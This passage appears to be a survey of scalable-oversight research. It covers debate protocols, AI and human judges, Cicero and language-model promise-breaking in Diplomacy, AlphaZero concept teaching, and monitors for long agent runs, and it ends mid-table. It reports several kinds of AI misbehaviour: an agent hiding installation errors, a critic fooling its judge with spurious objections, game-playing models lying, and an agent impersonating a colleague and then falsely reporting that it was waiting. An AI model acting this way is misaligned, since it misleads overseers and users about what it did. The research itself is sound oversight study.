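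Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, examine what a check on a model's claim has to guarantee. In their example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer compares parts of it with fixed records of when speakers and rooms are available. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. If there are 100 requirements and the organizer picks one at random to check, a schedule with a conflict will fail at least 1% of the time, no matter how well the model argues.

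With only one conflict, though, the organizer would probably have to make many random checks to find it. An opponent who had already found the conflict could point to it, and a single check would settle the question. This is a good argument for combining debate with checkable records, because the opponent knows where to look and the judge doesn't have to trust the opponent. The combination works less well for the claim that there are no conflicts, because no single entry in the schedule can prove that. The judge has to trust that the opponent searched properly and found nothing.

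The records also have to be outside the debaters' control. In the CUDA example, a second AI system could argue that the installation had failed, but it could not quote an error from the log because the agent had discarded the message. If the second system had access to the computer, it could ask for a simple test of whether a program can use CUDA. The judge could read the result quickly, and could rely on it as long as the agent that hid the error could not change it.

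## Debates about problems the judge cannot solve

A judge who can see all the relevant facts may still be unable to work out the answer. For example, someone with a complete list of a company's million payments couldn't add them up by hand to check the total. A debate can help by narrowing the disagreement to something small enough for the judge to check.

### From a long sum to one number

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about the sum of eight payments, and the judge has time only for a few easy additions. The payments are 14, 27, 8, 31, 19, 5, 42 and 16. They add up to 162, but Alice claims 172.

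1. The judge asks Alice for the total of each half. She gives 80 for the first four payments and 92 for the last four. These add up to 172, so the debate continues.
2. Bob says that the 92 is wrong. Alice splits it into 24 for 19 and 5, and 68 for the last two payments.
3. Bob says that the 68 is wrong. Alice splits it into 42 and 26.
4. Bob says that the last payment is not 26. The judge looks at the list, sees 16, and rules against Alice.

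Alice could have put the mistake elsewhere but could not have removed it, because two correct halves cannot add up to a wrong total. If she had given the correct total, Bob would have had no wrong part to point to. Each round halves the number of payments in dispute, so a dispute over a million payments takes about 20 rounds.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) apply this method to the much harder question of how many prime numbers there are below a certain limit. If the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, nobody could test all the numbers, but after 100 rounds of halving the judge would have to test only one. They compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a move is good, but can watch two strong players continue the game and count the score at the end.

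### What the 2018 result assumes

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The judge in the 2018 result works in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system can offer an answer with evidence to check, the judge can solve the problems in NP. With two debaters and a polynomial number of turns, the judge can solve the problems in PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

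In symbols, Alice can win a debate about a question *q* if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

This means Alice has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she has an answer (*x*₂), and so on until the judge H rules in her favor. The judge hears only one line of argument out of a huge number. That line is good evidence about the others only if both debaters chose the best statements available.

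The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never miss a good reply. It also replaces the human judge with an algorithm that applies its rule without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and worry that people may reject a correct argument because it contradicts something they already believe.

Zhang and colleagues model a human judge who makes mistakes. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to get through but gives a true claim more chances to fail. A judge who gets each step right 98% of the time will get 20 steps in a row right only 67% of the time. Several small checks can still be better than one large one if they are much easier. In an example about multiplying matrices, five small random checks met the targets for both kinds of error, while a single large check with the same total effort did not. This result depends on how difficult the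 researchers assumed each check to be. They also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of the same step varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The judge may not have to check many steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes out her entire calculation and Bob points to one mistake in it. If a circuit of about a million logic gates performs the calculation, the judge reads only 23 bits. Twenty identify the gate Bob means, and the other three are its output and its two inputs. The judge then checks whether that output follows from those inputs. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit. Bob has much more work to do than the judge, because he has to find the mistake among a million gates.

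### What the judge has to be able to check

In the payments example, the judge could settle the debate by looking at the list. Any debate of this kind has to end with a step of reasoning that the judge can follow or a fact that the judge can look up.

The judge does not have to understand every word of a step in an argument to check it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters could narrow the dispute to a single inference whose logical form the judge can check, even if some of the terms are unfamiliar.

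*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a debate that ends in a fact the judge can check. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second challenges a step that calls a library (a collection of ready-made code). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version and settle the dispute without understanding the program.

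If the judge cannot access the live system, each debater can name a different version and the judge cannot tell who is right. The debate has reduced a question that was too hard for the judge to a simple fact that the judge cannot check. More rounds would not help, because the disagreement cannot be narrowed any further. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss. Debating whether the coin landed heads or tails is useless if the judge never sees it.

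### Evidence that has to stay private

Sometimes a debater could reveal the missing fact but has a good reason not to. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) describe a company whose AI system has designed a drug. A possible partner wants evidence that the drug works, but its structure is a trade secret, and any sample sent to a laboratory would reveal it. Chiesa et al. prove that no method can verify every claim of this kind while keeping the secret, even if the judge has plenty of time.

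The proof uses a table with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test. The results are random, so the only way to learn one is to look it up, which requires naming the molecule. The company claims to know a molecule that passes every test. A cheating company could pick any molecule and send the same messages that an honest company would send if that molecule had passed. The judge can't tell the two cases apart unless it looks at that molecule's row. A method that catches cheats must therefore lead the judge to the right row in the honest case too, which reveals the secret.

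Adding a second debater does not avoid this. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together can do no better than a single judge, and the same proof applies.

The theorem does not rule out private evidence for every claim. Chiesa and colleagues also offer a way around it, in which the laboratory digitally signs each result. The AI system can then use standard cryptography to prove that it holds signed results showing that some molecule passed, without revealing which one. The partner no longer has to look at the results, but must trust the laboratory to sign only genuine ones.

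### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, the dishonest debater breaks a claim into parts so that both debaters know one part must be false but neither can tell which. This differs from the dispute about payments, where Bob knew which half was wrong.

Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show, without finding a factor, that the number is not prime. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on ordinary computers. If he guesses wrong, the debate narrows to a number that isn't a factor, and the judge rules for Alice.

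Bob could win this dispute by showing the judge the quick test, but the rules only let him challenge one of Alice's claims, and other problems may have no such test. The 2018 result avoids the difficulty by giving Bob unlimited computing power. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in debate experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

In one earlier solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debater with the correct answer can expect a higher reward even with limited computing time. But Alice has to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. For the software change, she would have to document in detail why every piece of the code works.

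### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol asks Bob for probabilities instead of a specific mistake. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*.

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates how likely the claim in question is to be true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
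4. They break that claim down in the same way, until they reach one that a human can judge.

In the last round, Alice's reward is

*direction* × (*answer* − *p*)

The direction is 1 if Alice said Bob's probability *p* was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. The answer is 1 if the human judge finds the claim true, and 0 otherwise. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The earlier rounds work similarly, but they check whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other.

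Bob can now handle the ten ranges without finding the factor. He says that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, but that the chance of all ten containing none is zero. If Alice picks a range without knowing where the factor is and says that 90% is too low, she will gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She also gets an initial reward for agreeing with Bob's first estimate. Since Bob gave her claim that the number was prime no chance of being true, she would have done better to say that it was not prime.

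Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can hardly exploit. But he needs more computing power than Alice, and the extra amount includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so the method is practical only if Alice breaks claims into a few parts at a time.

The protocol also needs correct arguments to be *stable*, so that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong.

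Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong. In the worst case, a random quarter of them is always wrong, so each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, which gives ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps that all have to be right fails if a single step is wrong. If one random step is always wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, so ρ = 100.

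If there are *d* levels of splitting, a truthful prover can count on an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. With one level, that is 1/16 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the proof. The protocol may reject a correct argument if Alice cannot find a stable way to present it, because it can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. But an honest Bob can still beat false arguments that are unstable, so the cost of instability is lost usefulness and not false conclusions. (The definition of stability here comes from a July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the original theorem.)

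### A critic for a weaker judge

The theory leaves open whether real models argue and judge well enough. In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether a critic helps a weaker model label answers as right or wrong, as a reward signal requires. A strong model attempted 976 programming problems or 120 puzzles that require inferring a rule from grids. The same model then acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. In the comparison, the solver argued for its answer without a critic.

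The researchers measured the judge's accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Judge's own success rate | Gain in macro-F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
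| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 65.2% | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said, though with only five pairs of models, this explanation is still a hypothesis. The smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarized the critic's remarks. A judge's ability to solve the problems does not explain which judges benefited, since Gemini 3 Flash solved the fewest and gained a lot. Rebuttals made almost no difference, so one critique was enough.

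Better labels do not guarantee better training, because a model can learn to exploit the remaining errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (August 2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the share of correct solutions peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, the share peaked at 74.7% and held up much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

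The gain of two points is small, but staying near the peak matters more in practice because developers who have no correct answers can't tell when to stop training. The result also depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favored long critiques. Kenton and colleagues admit that the limit may keep a critic from explaining a complicated mistake. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and others in which the critic did learn to fool the judge with spurious objections. The model in that experiment had nearly mastered its easier problems before training began.

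### Letting the debaters agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested a cooperative alternative to debate. They collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In *disagreement resolution*, the models looked for the premise or step on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. Two much weaker models served as judges.

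| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| First answer of the better model in each pair | 64.6% |

Guessing between the two answers would have been right half the time, so debate did not usefully help these judges choose. Cooperation did better, but its success had little to do with the judges. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judges accepted 605 of the 607 answers the models agreed on. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the models settled on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and a judge who accepts whatever the models agree on has no protection if both are wrong or colluding. With stronger judges, debate did about three points better than cooperation.

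### People and AI models as judges

In October, Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges on little-known facts about science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements, with three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the 507 participants in the human experiments started with a false general belief about the topic. In one example, people who believe that supersonic passenger planes never existed are likely to choose the wrong statement about US policy toward them.

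Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%. The group that read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a little of its gain may be due to chance. When groups of people voted, with votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate. Discussion among the judges did not increase accuracy further.

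After debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but other AI judges did worse. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite statistically significant, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate. The researchers tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing some models to hold false beliefs. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debates. But it may have been following the instruction to hold the belief, so this is weak evidence of how it would revise a belief of its own.

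### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Judges | With debate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, May | AI | Better labels in three of five pairs | One consultant |
| Jiang and colleagues, July | AI | 49.2% correct | 57.0% with separate consultants, 62.1% with cooperation |
| Kenton and colleagues, August | AI | 74.7% correct at the peak of training | 72.6% without a critic |
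| Carro and colleagues, October | People | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | Consultancy: 51.3% before, 48.8% after |
| Carro and colleagues, October | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% before, 79.0% after | Consultancy: 84.4% before, 76.6% after |

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict between the July results and those from the other months. A critic can show a judge an input that makes a program fail, or a line where a calculation goes wrong, but a dispute about graduate-level chemistry may come down to a fact or an inference that a weak judge cannot check. The results also depended on the judge. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o-mini was right after 64% to 69% of debates and Gemma-3-4B after 47% to 50%, though both did about equally badly on their own.

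The rules also differed, since the critic in May could agree with a correct solution, while the debaters in July had to keep defending their first answers even if they later reached different ones. The baseline matters too, because debate compares less favorably with two consultants than with a judge working alone. In October, consultants had to defend false statements half the time, which usually favors debate, but debate still did not significantly outperform consultancy with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

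Oversight is generally harder when the gap in ability between judge and debater is larger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarizes a 2025 study in which Engels and others measured this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They compared debate with the party game Mafia, a wargame, and a task about code with hidden backdoors. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ratings, but oversight was less likely to succeed in all four as the supervised system grew stronger.

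However, the size of the gap between judge and debaters cannot fully explain why people and AI judges differed. People were presumably furthest behind the debaters in October, yet they improved while several of the AI judges got worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, their human result partly reflects missing knowledge and may not extend to problems that people couldn't solve even with all the facts.

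AI judges can stand in for people only if they make similar mistakes. The October study compared AI and human judges on short factual claims. The experiments on programming, mathematics and expert questions had no human judges, so they do not show whether a person would have noticed the faulty program or been misled by the long critiques that misled the smaller Gemini model.

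## Messages in Diplomacy and concepts from superhuman chess

A debate has to give its judge something to check before the verdict, but sometimes the evidence arrives only afterward. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same moment. Each order tells an army or fleet to stay, move, or support another unit, which may belong to another player. Players spend much of the negotiation asking for support and promising it. The promises aren't binding, but a few minutes later everyone can compare the orders with what the players said.

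### How Cicero ties messages to moves

In 2022, researchers at Meta published Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy in ordinary English. It entered 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes its two main parts, a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages to fit the plan. The planner gives the language model an *intent*, which is a list of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the language model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

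To learn this link, the language model needed human messages labeled with intents. The orders players later gave would be wrong labels when a player was lying or changed plans, so the researchers trained another model to predict moves from conversations, using only cases in which a lie detector classified the player as truthful. To label a message, they gave this model the conversation up to that point, with an invented agreement added at the end. The label was what the model predicted the two players would do if they stopped talking there. On a small test set, the labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

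During play, the planner gives the language model the moves Cicero currently intends to make. Experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the model was given the state of the board but not those moves. A filter then removes some messages that contradict the plan. Another filter blocks messages that would help an opponent exploit the plan, so Cicero can still keep an attack secret by not mentioning it.

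Cicero doesn't classify the messages it receives as honest or dishonest. It predicts what the sender will do by assuming that the sender picks the policy π with the highest value of

U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the policy's value to the sender, τ is the mix of moves people tend to make after such a conversation, and D is the same divergence Andreas and colleagues used to compare beliefs. A larger λ makes the prediction follow the conversation more and the sender's interests less.

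In one example, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw its fleet, and it pulled back its own forces. When England accepted on the condition that France leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies on the coast, because leaving would have exposed it to attack.

### A broken promise that was not a lie

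*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) describes a negotiation in which England offers to support a German fleet into Sweden, and Germany agrees to go there. Suppose Germany means it, but minutes later Russia warns Germany that France is about to attack Denmark. Germany sends the fleet to Denmark instead and doesn't tell England.

England sees Germany promise to go to Sweden and order a move to Denmark. It would have seen the same promise and order if Germany had planned to go to Denmark from the start.

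| Germany's plan when it promises Sweden | Germany's order | Promise | Was it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Sweden | Kept | No |
| Sweden | Denmark, after the warning | Broken | No |
| Denmark | Denmark | Broken | Yes |
| Denmark | Sweden, after France makes peace | Kept | Yes |

When lies are rare, many broken promises may have been honest. Suppose 10 promises in 100 are lies, and players change their plans after one promise in ten, whether or not they were lying. Nine of the lies are then broken, and one is kept by accident. Nine of the 90 honest promises are also broken, so half of the 18 broken promises were honest.

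Wongkamjan and colleagues count Germany's silent change of plan as deception anyway, because it leaves England with a false belief. That definition suits a player who only needs to know where the fleet will go. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI system is honest also needs to know what it was planning when it sent the message. Cicero recalculates its intent every time it sends or receives a message and acts on the latest version, so it can break a promise that matched its plan when the promise was made.

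### Comparing promises with orders

In 2020, Peskov and co-authors published a dataset of twelve games in which senders marked the messages where they were lying and receivers marked the ones they suspected. If the players were honest with the researchers, the senders' marks record whether they were lying, which the orders can't show. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorted these lies by type and found that lies about moves made up less than 1.7% of all messages. Other lies, such as a false report of what a third player said, may never conflict with an order.

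Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same kind of marking in 24 games between people and copies of Cicero. The players knew they might be dealing with a computer. Software translated the messages into moves and flagged a broken commitment whenever a promised move was missing from the sender's final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Marked as lies by the sender | Suspected by the recipient |
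|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | – |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | – | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | – | – |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, but the software flagged Cicero's messages as broken commitments only half as often as people's. This is some evidence that Cicero kept its word better than people did, but it is not strong. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the flags were correct, and the software missed 29% of the broken commitments. The comparison is fair only if the software made similar mistakes with Cicero and with people.

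People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, while the software flagged only 98, so the orders could not have exposed most of the lies. In one game, a person playing Italy falsely agreed to an alliance with Turkey against Austria. The message mentioned no particular move, so there was nothing to compare with the orders. The recipients also did badly, catching only five of the 45 lies that people told each other. If they had marked 162 messages at random, they would have caught about three.

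Winning is no substitute for this kind of check because, as with the cars in the fog, good results did not depend much on understanding. Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play each other 180 times, and in some games they replaced the messages with random ones from old games. The best form of communication added only 0.2 supply centers (the territories that decide the game) compared with random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

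### Promises by language models

Cicero needed special training, but general-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to identify the promises made by four models playing France and check them against the next set of orders. The models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. These figures are not comparable with the figure of about 1% in the Cicero study, because that is a share of all messages, not just promises.

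The models broke about 60% to 78% of their promises to support a unit or join an attack, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Incompetence may also explain part of the difference. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but support requires a correct order. The researchers found in another experiment that models' support orders were often invalid, so a model that tried to keep its promise but got the order wrong could be counted as breaking it. The judging was also only moderately reliable, with 84% agreement among three runs of GPT-4o on 50 messages.

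In a seemingly contrary result from *SPIN-Bench* (2025), another language model judged that more than 98% of models' Diplomacy messages matched the objectives those models had stated. This doesn't show that the messages matched the models' orders, because a model can state an objective, write messages that serve it, and still give different orders.

The simplest way to tell a lie from a changed plan is to record the plan before the announcement. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three frontier models in six repeated games. In every round, each model wrote down a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the departures from an announcement were already in the private plan, so few were changes of mind. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements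 in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as non-binding, which put the trusting models at a disadvantage from the first round to the last.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), by contrast, the researchers assigned the models' announcements so that every model had the same opportunities to deviate. A model that acts differently from its announcement has broken a commitment made in its name, but it hasn't misreported its own plan.

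A private plan is also a message, and a model that expected someone to read it could write a harmless one. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) examined activations instead. In its games, a random error sometimes reversed an agent's move, so an agent could break a promise it had meant to keep. The paper tested whether classifiers could separate planned lies from these accidents in 1,261 rounds where agents that usually lied had promised to cooperate. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier given the messages scored 0.65 and one given the activations scored 1.00.

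The perfect score is less surprising given that the activations came from the moment when the agent chose its move, so they may have contained the choice that the error later reversed. Only 25 of the rounds were accidents, and the researchers knew which ones because their own software had caused them. An evaluator of a real agent would have no such record.

Players can check promises against later events in Diplomacy because the rules force everyone to reveal their orders in a form everyone can read. Hindsight feedback for shopping chatbots relied on a similar disclosure, though there a simulation supplied the outcome. England sees Germany's orders too late to help it this turn, but soon enough to decide whether to trust Germany on the next. This protects England only if Germany's past behavior predicts its future behavior. A player who keeps nine small promises to prepare for one large betrayal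 has a perfect record until the betrayal.

### Finding concepts that people don't have

Both players in chess see the whole board, so there are no hidden orders to reveal. However, people lack the competence to judge a superhuman program's moves. Debate can help with that, but it needs an argument to examine, and a chess program outputs only a move and a line of play.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the center from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy,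 but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the unfamiliar part. They started from positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Before moving, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line it preferred with worse lines that it had also considered. They represent a concept as a vector *v* that separates the two:

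*v* · *z*⁺ₜ > *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the network's activations *t* moves into the preferred line and the worse one. The product measures how strongly the concept is present, so it must be larger for the preferred line at every step. (For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.) The method looks for a vector that meets this condition and has few nonzero entries, to leave out irrelevant information. Other positions in which the same vector separates good lines from bad ones serve as examples of the concept.

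Most of these vectors represent something people already know or something that applies to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

The first was *teachability*. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of a concept's test positions. It trained on some examples of the concept and was then tested on new ones. Students improved much more after training on these examples than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which suggests that the examples had something useful in common. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

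The second was *novelty*. The researchers collected AlphaZero's activations for positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each collection. They then tried to rebuild *v* as a weighted sum of patterns from one set or the other:

novelty = (error with patterns from human games) − (error with patterns from AlphaZero's games)

A concept passed only if the result was positive for every number of patterns tested. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters. Passing shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a grandmaster might still know the idea and rarely use it.

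### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best moves in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words.

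| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. White stands better after this trade because of the weakness, and would be lost without it. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterward.

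All four players improved, but that would happen by chance one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain per concept was statistically significant, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

The larger problem is that the study had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers in this study tended to be strange, and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this caliber already look for unusual ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions before taking the same final test, as some of the student networks did. As it stands, the study gives reasonable evidence that grandmasters can get better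 at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but weak evidence that the particular concepts were responsible.

It also doesn't show that anyone can say what the concepts are. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't clear what the bishop puzzle has in common with another puzzle for the same concept. Teaching by example doesn't require putting a concept into words, so a player can learn a useful skill even if no one can name the concept the vector represents.

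The study counted an answer as correct if it matched what AlphaZero would have played. This is acceptable in chess because AlphaZero's results show that its judgment is generally better than a grandmaster's, even if people don't understand its reasons. But the grandmasters did not go on to play games that might have shown whether the lessons made them stronger. Agreement with a teacher is a good measure only if something else shows that the teacher is right. With enough examples, a garage's customers could also learn to predict which cars it will say need new brakes, even if it says so to sell brake pads.

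## Long agent runs that people see only in part

Someone who gives an AI agent a long programming job usually sees only the finished program and a short report. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare two language models on 100 exam questions. The agent takes thousands of actions over several hours, then reports in a few sentences that all the tests passed and that model A won. The instructions don't say how to treat unanswered questions, so the agent leaves them out of the average, and the user never learns of this choice. Model A answered 50 questions and got 45 right, for a score of 90%. Model B answered all 100 and got 80 right, for a score of 80%. If unanswered questions had counted as wrong, model A would have scored 45% and lost.

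The agent didn't hide anything, unlike the one that discarded error messages during the CUDA installation. Its choice is in the code and probably in the log, but the user would have to find it and realize that it mattered. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found the same pattern throughout research on long tasks, where a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as the number of steps grows.

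The log often contains the evidence an evaluator needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In another run the paper describes, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question over the company chat. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The percentages come from annotations by Claude, which rated its confidence as high for only 38 runs. The study also left out seven records of more than 200,000 characters because they were too long to read in one pass, so it provides little evidence about the longest runs.

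### Finding the decisions a user should check

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) introduced AgentMonBench, which tests language models as *monitors*. A monitor has to point out decisions the user should check and say where the evidence is. The benchmark has three sets of 100 examples, and the ground truth for each set was obtained in a different way.

- *SpecGAP* starts from a detailed task document and a program that follows it. The researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents, and the monitor has to find the behavior that the shortened document no longer specifies, such as the treatment of unanswered questions. The researchers know what is missing because they removed it, and human reviewers confirmed which code implements each requirement.
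- *SilentSwap* keeps the document and changes the program in five places. A program might now accept answers similar to the correct one, for example, when the document requires an exact match. The program's own tests still pass. For each change, the researchers wrote an extra test that passes on the original program and fails on the altered one. They also checked that the other four changes did not set it off.
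- *FeedbackTrace* uses real sessions in which a programmer later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees the session only up to the objection. The researchers used the objection to locate the decision, then marked one or two earlier passages that prove the agent made it.

Like the shopping study, FeedbackTrace depends on hindsight, so it can include only decisions that someone eventually noticed. Language models helped draft the reference answers for all three sets. People reviewed them, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 92% to 94%.

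The benchmark has nine scores, all between 0 and 1. Fixed rules determine localization F1, the localization score and the evidence hit rate, and two language models judge the other six.

| Test set | Score | What it measures |
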